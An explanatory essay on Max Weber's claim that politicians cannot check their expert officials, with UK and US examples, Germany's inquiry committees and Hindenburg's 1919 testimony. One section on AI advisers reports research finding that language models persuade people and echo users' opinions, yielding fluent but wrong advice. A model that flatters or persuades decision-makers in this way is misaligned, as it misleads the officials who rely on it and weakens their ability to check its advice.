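# Max Weber on expert officials and lay politicians, and what his argument says about AI advisers

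## Those who decide and those who know

Elected politicians decide matters that their advisers usually understand better than they do. A health minister rules on a vaccine contract and a legislator votes on bank capital rules, and neither needs a qualification in the subject to hold office. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) held that such a politician is a dilettante compared with his trained officials, and so cannot check the advice he depends on. The problem has taken a new form now that software can write advice.

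### The people involved

A minister is a politician who runs a government department or part of one. In the United Kingdom, the prime minister picks about 100 ministers from the two Houses of Parliament, according to *Central government and the civil service* by Northern Bridge, a university consortium. The most senior ministers sit in the Cabinet. Ministers must account to Parliament for everything their departments do, including much work that no minister sees.

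Permanent officials, the career civil servants who stay in post when ministers change, do that work. The most senior one in each department, the permanent secretary, is the minister's principal adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (October 2025) requires ministers to give "fair consideration and due weight" to civil servants' impartial advice, alongside any other advice they take. To meet this duty, a minister must be able to judge how much weight the advice deserves.

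A special adviser is a temporary, political aide. The minister chooses him, the prime minister approves the choice in writing, and he leaves when the minister does. He counts as a civil servant but need not be impartial. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) allows him to ask officials for data and internal analyses, meet them about the advice they are preparing, and comment on their drafts, though he may "not suppress or supplant" them. He cannot spend public money or manage permanent officials. Some special advisers are specialists in a field, and a hydrologist, for example, would help a minister more with floods than a speechwriter would.

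Legislators are the members of a parliament or congress. They include British ministers but not American cabinet secretaries, who cannot sit in Congress. Legislatures do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of members who examine a bill or oversee one area of government and can call witnesses. Legislative staff work for the legislature and do not answer to the executive, the branch of government that ministers or a president direct. Some staff serve a single member, some serve a committee, and others belong to shared research bodies. The US Congress has several of these bodies, including the Congressional Budget Office, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Research Service describes its analysts as working exclusively for Congress, in confidence and without party allegiance.

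### Who writes the law

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, officials prepare the bills in the government's programme. *Legislative process*, the government's guide to how a bill becomes law, describes the steps. Once the Cabinet has given a proposal a place in the programme, the department forms a bill team. Policy officials write instructions for the department's lawyers, who turn them into instructions for the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters. The drafters and the department exchange drafts until both are satisfied. A Cabinet committee then clears the text, and a minister introduces the bill.

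Most members of Parliament first see the bill at this point, unless the government has published a draft. They debate its principles at second reading and then vote, and governments rarely lose. A committee then goes through the bill line by line, in some cases after taking evidence. Three to five years after the bill has passed, the department that wrote it should make the first assessment of how the act has worked and send it to a Commons committee, which decides whether to look further.

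Congress works apart from the executive. Only its members may introduce a bill, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, updated in 2025, locates "the engine of legislative ideas and action" in Congress itself. Much of its policy expertise is in the standing committees, where members often serve for many years. Legislators don't have to go through an executive department to draft a bill, because each chamber employs lawyers who put proposals into legal language. In the House of Representatives, nearly everyone uses them. The president proposes a budget, suggests bills that a friendly member may introduce for him, and can veto what Congress passes. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

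As in Congress, any member of the British Parliament may introduce a bill, although *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) claims that legislators in other countries generally cannot initiate proposals of their own. The larger difference is in the help members get. A British member without a government post has no bill team to prepare the bill, while a member of Congress can call on the chamber's lawyers, the committee's staff and the Congressional Research Service.

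In London, therefore, the dependence on experts is mainly within the executive. The minister relies on his officials, and Parliament relies on what the minister tells it. In Washington, legislators who want to write laws on floods or banks need their own knowledge or must get it from the agencies and interest groups that testify at their hearings.

### A minister with one day to decide

In an invented example, the official in charge of flood risk sends her minister a 200-page plan for a wall to defend a river town, and she needs his approval by the next evening. The wall's height depends on hydrology, the study of how water moves through land and rivers. Her engineers used fifty years of readings from a river gauge to estimate the flow that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year, then ran a computer model to find how high the water would stand in each street at that flow.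 The minister can question her for an hour, but he cannot redo the hydrology.

The minister can check some of the plan himself. If the wall holds against everything short of the 1% flood, and one year's weather does not affect the next, then the chance that water comes over it at least once in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. He can work this out with a calculator and catch an author who promises that the town will be safe for a generation. He can't check the 1% figure this way. The engineers had to estimate it from fifty years of readings, which may not include a flood that large, and their answer depends on which statistical curve they fitted and whether they assumed that future rain will resemble past rain. If they chose badly and the true figure is 2% a year, the thirty-year chance is about 45%, and he could not tell from the 200 pages that anything was wrong.

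The minister has no training in the subject, so he lacks technical knowledge, the kind that comes from specialist education and that an outsider could learn or hire. He also lacks official information, meaning facts that come only from holding the office, such as the gauge readings, the contractors' bids and the inspection reports on the old embankment. A professor of hydrology who became minister that morning would have all the technical knowledge but would still not know that an inspector found a crack in the embankment in March.

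Most obviously, the minister lacks time. At two and a half minutes a page, 200 pages take more than eight hours to read, which is his whole day. He also lacks counter-expertise, which is advice from someone with no stake in the first adviser's answer that he can compare with it. Even a minister with the training, the files and a free month would want a second opinion, because competent engineers fit different curves to the same readings.

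Fixing one shortage may do nothing for another. A minister with money can hire a consultant, but without the files the consultant can comment only on what the plan's author chose to include. Access to the files doesn't help a minister who cannot read a flow record. An extra month is useful if he spends it finding someone to ask, but that person should not be a colleague of the author who starts from the same estimate of the flow.

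### Deferring, being persuaded and checking

Suppose the minister signs. He may have deferred to the author, approving the wall because she is the flood expert, in which case he would have approved a lower wall if she had recommended one. Or she may have persuaded him by explaining her reasons, which he found good. To check her advice, he also needs a way, independent of her word, to find out if the plan is wrong. He could use a second engineer's estimate from the raw gauge readings. A record of how her earlier forecasts turned out would also work, though less well.

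Persuasion is easily mistaken for checking, especially by a minister who has just spent an hour asking sharp questions and getting good answers. An articulate official can give much the same answers whether her estimate is sound or faulty, and she may believe them just as sincerely. The way to tell persuasion from checking is to ask what the minister would have done if the advice had been bad. He would have signed if he was deferring to her, and probably also if she had persuaded him, unless the fault lay in a part of the argument that a layman can follow.

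Deference can still be sensible. A minister who insisted on checking everything would decide very little, and a minister loses almost nothing by taking the word of an adviser who is usually right and shares his aims. But a minister who can only defer has no good way of knowing whether his adviser is like that.

In February 2014, floods covered much of the Somerset Levels, a low-lying district in south-west England. Farmers and others had been calling for at least six months for the government to dredge the local rivers, but it had declined to pay. Eric Pickles, the minister temporarily in charge of the response, apologised on television. According to Channel 4 News, he said that ministers had "perhaps relied too much" on the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence, and added, "we thought we were dealing with experts".

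Ministers then reversed their position and backed a £4 million plan to dredge 8 kilometres of two rivers. The agency's most senior flood expert, David Rooke, said that ministers had not asked him whether this was worth the money. His engineers expected only "marginal benefits", according to *Government's £4m fund to dredge rivers in Somerset...*, an article from the Oxford Martin School. *UK weather*, in The Independent, reported that water specialists also thought dredging would make little difference. This gave ministers a second opinion of sorts, but through a newspaper and after they had taken their position in public.

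Pickles was under heavy criticism and had good reason to shift the blame to the agency, and the same specialists blamed ministers for cutting spending on environmental work. His account is therefore weak evidence of the reasons for the earlier refusal. If it is roughly accurate, though, ministers first deferred to the agency and then stopped, and he does not describe anyone checking the advice at either stage. If the engineers were right about dredging, the decision he apologised for was the better of the two.

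### Advice from a machine

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training, some of it on people's ratings of its replies, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. If an official gives such a model the flood plan and asks for a summary, it generates the summary a word or part of a word at a time. An AI agent is a system that connects a language model to tools and lets it work in a loop. The language model's output triggers an action, such as searching a department's files or running the flood model again, and the result goes back to the language model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished, with little or no human direction between steps. A language model or an agent becomes an AI adviser when a politician or official takes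 analysis, options or recommendations from it and a person keeps the right to decide.

The old difficulty about persuasion is acute with AI advisers because they write fluently. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, reviewed trials in which messages from language models shifted people's political views. In one, messages from GPT-3, an early model, raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4% on average. They also report that models are prone to produce unreliable facts and tend to echo the user's opinions, because the people who rate replies during training reward agreement. The trials tested since-replaced models on members of the public, so they are weak evidence of how a minister would respond today. But a system can plainly be persuasive and wrong at once, and a minister who already favours the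 wall may get back a well-written case for it.

Such a system can influence decisions without any change in the law. The minister still signs, and Parliament still holds him to account. But if an AI adviser reduces the 200 pages to two, with three options, he will probably never consider the options it left out, and he will not worry about a doubt over the gauge readings if the summary omits it. Human advisers have always had this kind of influence. *Attorney General provides lawyers with new guidance*, in the Solicitors Journal, describes guidance issued to British government lawyers in 2026. Under it, a minister may go ahead with a policy that carries a high risk of defeat in court, provided that a tenable legal argument exists for it and he has had a full account of the risk. The minister decides whether to go ahead, but he will ordinarily need a lawyer to judge whether an argument is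 tenable, and that judgement determines whether he has a choice to make.

With an AI adviser, part of that influence passes to the company that trained the model, and part to whoever wrote its instructions and decided which files it could search. This could deepen the dependence that Weber described, relieve it, or shift it from permanent officials to the people who build and run the systems. The effect may differ between a legislator and a minister, because a minister has a department's files to give the system.

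## Weber's claim: why the politician faces officials as a dilettante

Weber came from a family of officials and thought Germany's civil service was the best in the world, but he objected to its members also governing. The most general version of his argument is the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, his posthumous treatise. A shortened version of the chapter appears in *Theoretical Genealogies*, part of an anthology on the state. Weber made the argument more heatedly in newspaper articles in 1917, which he turned into a pamphlet, *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (1918), subtitled a political critique of officialdom and the parties. The English translation, "Parliament and Government in Germany", is in his *Political Writings*. He returned to the subject in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture to students in Munich.

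### Germany after Bismarck

Otto von Bismarck was chancellor of the German Empire from its founding in 1871 until 1890. The emperor chose the chancellor, who could stay in office without a majority in the Reichstag, the elected parliament. Deputies could refuse money and vote down bills, but they could not pick or dismiss the people who ran the administration. Weber called their role "negative politics", in which they complained and amended while officials treated them as a nuisance and told them as little as possible. Article 9 of the constitution made this worse by barring anyone from sitting in both the Reichstag and the Bundesrat, the council of state governments to which the chancellor belonged. A party leader who took high office therefore had to give up his seat and, with it, most of his hold on his party.

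Weber blamed Bismarck for much of this. Bismarck had tolerated no independent political mind beside his own, and had passed off his personal rule as the emperor's. After he left, men with the outlook of career officials filled the top posts. Weber thought people with a talent for leadership saw how little a parliamentary deputy could achieve and went into business instead. His example was the head of the Krupp works, a former state official.

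When Weber wrote the articles, Germany was in its third year of war. He admired the way officials had organised the war effort but despaired of the policy behind it. He had opposed the decision to step up submarine warfare because he expected it to bring the United States into the war, which it did. But he traced the failure of policy back to peacetime. Emperor Wilhelm II had repeatedly intervened in foreign affairs in public, including in an interview with the *Daily Telegraph*, and Weber thought this had helped to unite other powers against Germany. Beetham (1974) recounts in *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics* that members of the government tolerated or even instigated these interventions, and that nobody resigned when they went wrong. Weber thought this happened because officials held posts meant for politicians. In a speech in 1909 he had already argued that America, France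 and Britain did better abroad with partly corrupt officials than Germany did with impeccable ones. The comparison is weak, though, because the four countries had different neighbours and allies. Weber was also writing as a campaigner for reform.

### From training to dependence

Weber argued that a modern state needs trained, full-time staff. Earlier states had often relied on notables, people of local standing who administered as an unpaid sideline. Trained officials were faster and more precise, and knew the files better, an advantage Weber compared to that of machines over handwork. In the United States, the winners of a presidential election used to replace hundreds of thousands of officials, down to the mail carriers, with amateurs, until the technical needs of administration forced the country to begin building a professional civil service. Once people have such a service, they can't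 do without it, because they couldn't improvise a replacement if its members stopped work.

Training gives officials technical knowledge, which for Weber included law and administrative procedure as well as engineering or statistics, because officials work by rules they have to learn. Ministers can take office without this knowledge. Under the old regime, Weber told his Munich audience, a man could become Prussian minister of education without attending a university, while the senior counsellors below him had to pass a prescribed examination. The counsellors knew far more than he did about the department's real problems, so in routine business the head of a division had more power than the minister.

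Officials also acquire official information, which Weber called *Dienstwissen*. It includes letters from foreign governments, census returns and inspection reports. A fact belongs in this category because of how it reaches officials, however easy it is to understand.

Official secrecy lets officials keep this information from outsiders. Weber accepted secrecy in diplomacy and military planning, where a rival may be listening. Elsewhere, he thought officials used the idea of the "official secret" to protect themselves from control. Secrecy can also protect their technical knowledge indirectly, because even an outside expert, such as a hydrologist, can do little without the files.

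Weber concluded that whoever formally rules is in "the position of a dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. He applied this to an absolute monarch, an elected president, a parliament that can vote ministers out, and even a whole people that can hold referendums. A revolution or a new constitution may change who has the right to decide, but the officials still have the training and the files. Weber used "dilettante" to describe this position, not as an insult, so even a distinguished lawyer who becomes minister of finance would count as a dilettante.

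### Each advantage without the others

Officials often have all three advantages at once, which makes it easy to treat them as one. Beetham reports a case from Weber in which much of the officials' advantage came from information. Suffrage reform was a recurring issue in Prussia and Russia, and only officials had the census statistics. They could therefore draft reforms that produced the result they wanted and present them as neutral calculation. The Prussian statistical bureau became skilled at designing reforms that would let few left liberals, and preferably no social democrats, into the Prussian parliament.

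This can take little skill, as a made-up example shows. A district has 1,000 voters, of whom 600 are workers and 400 are farmers. A bill grants a second vote to every man who has lived at one address for ten years. It looks to a deputy like a modest reward for settled habits. The official who drafted it has residence tables that the deputy has not seen, and he knows that 320 of the farmers qualify but only 100 of the workers, who move to find jobs. Any deputy with the tables could work out that the bill turns the workers' majority of 600 to 400 into a defeat by 720 to 700.

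Technical knowledge can matter even when officials hide nothing. Suppose a ministry issues a decree under a published law, and anyone can read both texts in a library. It may still take a trained lawyer to judge whether the law permits the decree, so a deputy without legal training gains little from reading them.

A department can be secretive without having either kind of knowledge. It may refuse to release a report that contains nothing of interest and that nobody there has understood. The deputies who asked for the report must still allow that it might have proved them wrong.

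### Frederick, Bismarck and the entrepreneur

Weber thought an absolute monarch, despite his power, was in one sense the weakest master officials could have, because he hears only from them. A constitutional king can also learn from public criticism. Weber's example was Frederick the Great, king of Prussia from 1740 to 1786. Frederick issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land, and in Weber's telling his officials ignored the decrees as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

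Weber gives no dates or documents for this story, and it can be read another way. Landlords profited from serfdom, so officials who were landlords, or who feared landlords, had reason to stall whether or not they knew more than the king. If Frederick was angry because earlier orders had come to nothing, he could see that his officials were disobeying him. In that case he lacked the means to make them obey, and better information would not have helped him much.

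Weber tells how Bismarck, over his years in power, got rid of every independent statesman and made his ministers dependent on him. When Bismarck resigned, he was surprised that they carried on with their work unconcerned, as if someone had changed one part in a machine. Weber concluded that a trained administration will work for anybody who gains control of it, and that even an enemy who occupies the country need only replace the top officials. The story is good evidence that officials outlast their rulers, but not that they dominate them, because Bismarck's men served his successor as readily as they had served him.

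Weber thought that business was the one field in which outsiders knew more than the officials. An entrepreneur knows his own business better than any ministry does, because his mistakes cost him money and may ruin him, while an official who gets a statistic wrong loses nothing. The entrepreneur's secrets are also safer, since he keeps them in private ledgers. When officials try to steer an industry, their measures therefore often have unintended effects, or the firms make them meaningless. The officials become the dilettantes, even though they have the law on their side. If Weber's explanation is right, training and files are not enough to make someone a reliable expert, and it also matters whether he suffers for his errors. Weber did not say the same of shareholders, who, he said in his Munich lecture, have as little influence over a company's management as a people has over its expert officials.

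### Why officials prefer an ill-informed parliament

Weber held that officials have interests of their own as a group. They want officials to still be able to rise to minister, and to work without outside criticism. Many sincerely believe they are more competent than deputies and stand above party. A parliament with its own knowledge of the facts would threaten all of this, so they resist its attempts to gather expert knowledge for itself, for instance from the businesses a policy affects. Weber wrote that they naturally prefer "a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament".

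Weber added that officials prefer a poorly informed parliament only as long as its ignorance does not hurt them. Officials who want money for a new railway, for example, have good reason to make sure that deputies understand the case for it. So officials can supply a great deal of information and still fit Weber's claim, provided that they choose which information to supply.

Parliament's ignorance then tends to perpetuate itself. Deputies who cannot get the facts make uninformed speeches, which officials take as proof that parliament does nothing but talk. Able people see this and choose other careers. Weber's remedy was a right of inquiry, the power to demand documents and compel officials and experts to answer questions.

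Weber knew of deputies who had escaped the general ignorance through hard work. Eugen Richter had mastered the budget so thoroughly that he could work out where the war minister had spent every penny. Officials in that part of the administration told Weber that Richter annoyed them but that they admired him. Richter was unpopular in his own party, but his knowledge made his position there unassailable. He was an exception to the claim that a parliamentarian must face officials as a dilettante, though only on the budget, and Weber thought he was probably the last deputy who could do this.

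### The official's duty and the politician's responsibility

Weber thought politicians and officials have different duties, so he did not want politicians to become experts or officials to become politicians. An official who believes an order is wrong should object, but if his superior insists, he must carry it out as faithfully as if he agreed with it. Weber regarded this as a point of honour. Without such self-denial, he said, the whole administration would fall to pieces.

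A politician who behaved like that would deserve contempt. He is personally responsible for what he does and cannot pass that responsibility to anyone else. He may compromise on lesser things, but if his master, whether a monarch or the electorate, will not let him do what he thinks essential, he should resign. In the flood example, an engineer who wanted a higher wall does her duty if she says so and then builds the lower one well. But a minister fails in his duty if he is convinced the lower wall will fail and signs the order only because the prime minister told him to.

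Officials and politicians also need different abilities. An official judges a situation by rules and technical knowledge, while a politician has to win allies and keep them. Beetham describes how Weber illustrated this with strikes during the war. German officials announced the rule that nobody negotiates with strikers. The British government looked for a compromise because it wanted to keep the workers' support for the war.

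On this view, setting political goals is not a matter of expertise, so specialists should not determine policy merely because they are specialists. Critics have charged that Weber separates facts from ends too sharply. Even if one accepts the separation, the minister must answer for the result when he chose only the goal and the engineers chose the means. If they underestimate the river's flow, he must take the blame for the flood even though he could not have caught the mistake.

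### Indispensable slaves did not rule

The argument so far shows that rulers need their officials, but Weber insisted that being needed does not in itself give officials power over the ruler. Some socialists expected workers to gain power because the economy could not run without them. Weber replied that slaves had been just as indispensable wherever free men shunned work, and they had not ruled. In a 1906 letter to the sociologist Robert Michels, he called the slaves of such societies ten times, even a thousand times, as necessary as the modern working class. He applied the same reasoning to officials, arguing that their growing numbers and the growing difficulty of doing without them did not settle how much weight their opinions carried. Yet in the same passage he called their power, under normal conditions, "overtowering".

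Weber does not say what separates the official from the slave, but an answer follows from his premises. A slave owner knew what he wanted and could see whether the slaves had ploughed the field. Because he needed them, they could in principle threaten to stop work, but rarely without terrible risk. An official's power comes from what the minister cannot see. The official writes the options from which the minister chooses, and often the report on how the choice turned out, so he has no need to threaten anyone. The minister's need for officials also matters, because it means he cannot escape the problem by doing without them. He can remove any one of them, which Weber thought was easy for a modern monarch with so many candidates waiting for promotion, but the replacement will have had the same training and will read the same files.

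Such knowledge gives the official power, but it harms the minister only if the official wants something different or is mistaken. Weber thought that their aims do diverge, and that in doubtful cases the officials' interest in their own power is decisive. Much of his evidence for this claim about officials' behavior comes from Prussia and Russia.

In Prussia, officials' social standing was a rival explanation for their power. Weber recognised, as Beetham notes, that Prussian officials came almost entirely from conservative social groups and supported those groups' interests. In 1899 several landowning officials who also sat as deputies defied the emperor's order to vote for a canal, and they lost their posts only for a time. Weber attributed their strength to their social standing. They could frustrate the emperor without knowing more than he did about canals, because he felt he had to take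 their class into account.

### Objections and replies

Officials disagree with one another, and a ruler can learn from their disagreements, though Weber often wrote as if "the bureaucracy" were of one mind. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Weber himself. Before 1905 the Russian ministries reported separately to the Tsar, and their officials spent a great deal of time trying to outwit one another. Early modern princes used such disagreement deliberately. They sat with a council of experts, read memoranda and counter-memoranda, and used one expert to keep the others in check.

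Weber gave reasons to doubt that this frees the ruler. He thought the quarrels between departments under a monarch were largely about who would get the next ministry. He also thought that a monarch who checks one official's report by asking another still depends on officials. Councils were slow, and rulers abandoned them when they wanted quick, unified decisions.

The point about going round in circles is overstated. If a Treasury engineer challenges the height of the flood wall, the minister learns that the figure is open to dispute, which he might never have learned from the 200 pages. He still may not know who is right, but he knows which figure to get another opinion on. He loses this benefit if the two engineers settle their differences before they write to him.

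Another fair objection is that ministers can overrule their advisers, as British ministers did in 2014 when they backed dredging in Somerset although the Environment Agency's engineers expected little from it. Weber could accept this, since he claimed that the expert was more powerful in routine business, and he left the minister free to give political directions. But a minister does not learn whether his engineers were right by overruling them. The objection shows that officials do not simply rule, though it does not refute Weber's claim that the politician cannot check their advice.

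A third difficulty is that Weber was describing an ideal type, a model that isolates typical features for comparison with real cases. He called his pure types border cases and said that historical reality is almost always mixed. Beetham adds that *Economy and Society* treats bureaucracy largely apart from political and social conflict, and that Weber supplied much of the missing context in his political writings. Those writings deal mainly with Germany and Russia, where nobody had effective political control over the officials. Quoting the line about the dilettante as a finding about every government therefore stretches it, although Weber invited this reading by writing that the master "always" finds himself in that position.

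The best defence is his comparison with England. He wrote that the trained permanent under-secretary has the same advantage over his minister there as in Germany, "but no more so", and he saw nothing wrong with that. But he denied that officials governed England, because its politicians had learned their trade in parliamentary committees that could obtain the facts. He flattered Westminster to shame his own countrymen, but the comparison separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Weber expected officials to know more than their ministers in every modern state, but to govern only where politicians had no means of finding out what the officials knew.

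## The right of inquiry: Weber's remedy and how it has worked

Weber wanted the Reichstag to have the powers that he thought had kept officials from governing England. Its standing committees would supervise the administration all year, and they could demand files, visit the places concerned, and question officials and experts under oath. The Reichstag had no right to do any of this, which Weber said condemned it to ignorance as well as amateurism. He proposed different remedies for amateurism, which is a lack of technical knowledge, and ignorance, which is a lack of official information.

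### Files, visits and witnesses

Suppose a committee takes up the plan for the flood wall. It orders the department to hand over the gauge readings, the bids and the inspection reports on the old embankment, so that members no longer depend on what the plan's author chose to include. Files contain only what somebody wrote down, so members also go to the river and look. If they are still unsure, they question the inspector under oath about what he found in March and whom he told, a step Weber reserved for extreme cases.

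Members cannot learn from any of this whether the engineers chose the right statistical curve. For technical knowledge, Weber wanted experts to testify under oath before the committee, which could summon the department's officials to the same inquiry. An outside hydrologist could explain why she would fit a different curve, and the department's engineer would have to answer her. Weber thought private advice, say from a member's friend who is an engineer, could never replace this. The friend has not seen the files, and nobody is there to contradict him.

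The right of inquiry also weakens official secrecy by giving officials a legal duty to answer. Weber did not expect parliament to use the right often, and he didn't want committees to publish long volumes of findings. He called it a "rod of chastisement" that would work mostly as a deterrent. A department head who knows a committee can inspect the department's files has a reason to answer an ordinary question properly. The right is therefore hard to evaluate, because there may be few inquiries to study where it works best.

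Weber wanted to protect diplomatic and military secrets and firms' technical processes. During the war, hundreds of people had heard confidential discussions of submarine warfare in the Reichstag's Main Committee, and some of what was said had reached the press. He thought a small committee with a duty of confidentiality should handle such matters.

### How laymen can judge experts

If the hydrologist and the engineer disagree, the members must judge between them without knowing any hydrology. The Finnish political scientist Kari Palonen finds Weber's answer in a 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences, which argued that scholars always study society from some particular viewpoint. On Palonen's reading, objectivity is a fair procedure for setting viewpoints against one another, and Weber's model for it was debate at Westminster. Palonen (2004) called this Weber's "parliamentary theory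 of knowledge" in *Max Weber, Parliamentarism and the Rhetorical Culture of Politics*. His later essay, *The Parliamentary Model of Rhetorical Political Theory*, applied it to officials. Officials know more than deputies, but they see a problem from the viewpoint of their own office. Deputies spend their careers hearing the case for and against, so they are practised at asking what an opponent would say.

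Haapala and Palonen (2025), in *The Political Value of Disputable Knowledge*, pair the officials' specialist knowledge with cross-examination, their official information with access to the sources, and their secrets with commissions of inquiry. This scheme is a little tidier than Weber's pamphlet, in which he names only two kinds of knowledge and treats secrecy as something officials do with one of them. They also say Weber recommended that committees question officials from rival ministries. In the passage they draw on, he mentions only experts and the officials of the department concerned, though the idea fits his account of princes who played their advisers off against each other.

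The procedure gives laymen part of what they need. When experts disagree, members learn which figure is in dispute and can ask each expert what evidence would change her mind, but they may still be unable to tell who is right. Haapala and Palonen found that in a September 1999 Bundestag debate on a plan to ban alcohol advertising, an opposition deputy and a junior minister cited conflicting scientific results. They also point out that lobbyists can present their interests as science. A committee can test such claims better than a full chamber because it can ask for the data and keep asking.

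Experts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. In another of their examples, a committee considering a new electoral system hears from constitutional lawyers, statisticians and political scientists. The witnesses may disagree about whether the main issue is the text of the constitution, the distribution of seats or fairness. Weber would have left it to the politicians to decide which issue matters most.

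### Why a minority should be able to start an inquiry

Weber took one objection from teachers of constitutional law seriously. The Reichstag decided its own procedure by majority vote, so the majority could refuse an inquiry or arrange one that found nothing unwelcome. Weber therefore proposed making inquiry a legal right of the minority. He suggested that 100 of the Reichstag's 397 members should be able to demand an inquiry. The minority would have seats on the committee, ask questions and publish its own report. He thought that in England only courtesy between the parties protected the minority in this way.

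The argument is stronger for the parliamentary government Weber wanted than for the system he lived under. The emperor's ministers did not belong to the Reichstag majority, so its members had no colleagues in office to protect. When the majority chooses the ministers, its members have a reason not to inspect the files, and the people who most want to inspect them are in opposition.

### A school for politicians

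Weber expected committees to produce politicians as well as information. He claimed that no significant English parliamentary leader had risen to power without committee work and experience of several departments. A member who questions a department month after month learns how it works, which he could not learn by giving set speeches to the full chamber, and his colleagues find out whether he is any good. Bruhns (2019), in *Le paradoxe de la « fabrique des hommes politiques »*, notes that admirers of Weber's ideal politician tend to forget this parliamentary setting. Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag, wrote a long article for the centenary of *Politics as a Vocation* without mentioning parliament.

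The English example is weak evidence that committees train good leaders, because ambitious members would have served on them anyway. Weber himself thought the training depended on a prospect of power. If the constitution kept party leaders out of government, he expected the parties to tie their committee members to petty instructions and use the committees to win small favours, making the committees a waste of everyone's time.

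### From the pamphlet into law

Weber took an unofficial part in the deliberations on Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919. Under its Article 34, one fifth of the members of parliament could demand a committee of inquiry or move that it hear particular evidence. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, an article on German case law, compares this with Article 44 of the Basic Law, the West German constitution of 1949 that now covers the whole country. Article 44 raises the threshold to one quarter. It requires the committee to follow the rules of criminal procedure and to take evidence in public, though members may close the hearing.

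An act of 2001 added the details. According to the English text published by the Bundestag, a committee must keep to the subject the Bundestag gave it, and its membership reflects the strength of the parties, so the government's supporters normally hold most of the seats. If the majority strikes out part of the proposed inquiry, the members who asked for it can appeal to the Federal Constitutional Court.

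The Bundestag elected in February 2025 has 630 members, so the one-quarter threshold for an inquiry is 158. The far-right Alternative for Germany won 152 seats, while the Greens and the Left, which refuse to work with it, won 149 between them. Neither side of the opposition can therefore force an inquiry alone. The Weimar threshold of one fifth would be 126, low enough for either side to reach. A lower threshold would help to expose the government's mistakes, but it would also give the far right a power that its opponents fear it would abuse.

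### Hindenburg before the committee

In August 1919, days after the Weimar constitution took effect, the National Assembly set up a committee to establish why the war had begun, why it had gone on so long and why Germany had lost. The Reichstagsprotokolle, the published record of proceedings, show that the Assembly lifted the duty of secrecy for officials who were to testify. Formally, the committee had much of what Weber had asked for.

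Some of the evidence was of the kind Weber had hoped for, because it let the public see who had been in charge. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor until 1917, testified about his dealings with the generals. A press report of December 1919, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, concluded that he had let men with stronger wills push him into taking responsibility for actions he disapproved of. One deputy brought up the historian Hans Delbrück, whose articles the military command in Berlin had banned. Delbrück had protested, without effect, that he had written them by agreement with the chancellor.

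The generals were harder to question. On 15 November, thousands of students and others cheered Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff on their way to the hearing, according to the Wanganui Herald's *The True Germany* (1919), and the committee had to postpone their evidence. The generals returned three days later with a mounted escort. Papers Past's *Hindenburg Speaks* reports that the committee put six questions to Hindenburg. The first was when the army command had decided that it could no longer put off unrestricted submarine warfare.

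The chairman had told Hindenburg not to read out a long statement or offer personal judgements. *"The Stab in the Back" Myth* (Lester, 2024) recounts that Hindenburg did both, using a text he had drafted with Ludendorff and the former interior minister Karl Helfferich. *Paul von Hindenburg's Testimony before the Parliamentary Investigatory Committee* (German History in Documents and Images) reproduces part of the transcript. Hindenburg blamed the parties and disloyal troops. The chairman protested that one remark was a value judgement, rang his bell amid the shouting, and asked him to continue. Hindenburg then quoted an unnamed English general as saying that the German army "was stabbed in the back".

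The quotation came from a newspaper's distortion of articles by a British general, and the claim was false. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hindenburg Spreads "Stab-in-the-Back" Myth* adds that military leaders had hidden the collapsing military situation from the public during the war. They then used the public's ignorance to blame others for the defeat.

The committee could make Hindenburg appear but could not make him keep to its questions. It did fine another witness, Helfferich, 300 marks. Some deputies moved to cancel the fine, and parliament never settled the motion. Helfferich reprinted his speeches to the committee in 1922, as an appendix to his *Reichstagsreden 1920-1922*. The transcript shows the chairman objecting to the kind of statement Hindenburg was making, but Weber's method required someone with the army's records to dispute whether it was true. The committee later obtained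 competing expert reports on the defeat, including one from Delbrück, but by then Hindenburg's account had spread.

In July 1925, a few months after Germans elected Hindenburg president, the committee agreed unanimously that it could not attach criminal guilt to anyone. It split along party lines on moral guilt, according to Papers Past's *Who Lost the War?*. The majority found no grounds for judgement against any individual, while the Socialists and Communists blamed Hindenburg and Ludendorff.

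This was an unusually hard case. The victors had just imposed a treaty that held Germany responsible for the war, and the government interfered because it feared that the committee would produce an admission of guilt. Civil servants and officers also resisted passively. An inquiry into a flood wall would face much less interference and resistance. But Weber had counted on publicity to educate people about their officials, and in November 1919 the crowd had chosen its side before it heard the evidence. If a witness is more popular than the committee, a public hearing can give him a platform.

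### What German governments may still withhold

Weber complained that officials decided for themselves what to keep secret. In Germany, a court can now review their reasons. The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) ruled that a confidentiality requirement in a contract or statute does not by itself justify refusing to answer a parliamentary question, and that any limit on the duty to answer must have a basis in the constitution. The court suggested that the government could give deputies sensitive answers under the Bundestag's secrecy rules, an arrangement that resembles Weber's small confidential committee. Taylor's *Ways of Making You Talk* contrasts the German decisions with Australia, where weak enforcement often lets the executive withhold information it has a legal duty to provide.

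The intelligence services are better protected. Opposition parties on a committee of inquiry wanted to read the lists of search terms that the US National Security Agency had supplied to German intelligence, but in 2016 the court let the government withhold them. The committee's members had to rely on a former judge specially appointed to examine the lists for them, another expert whose work they could not check.

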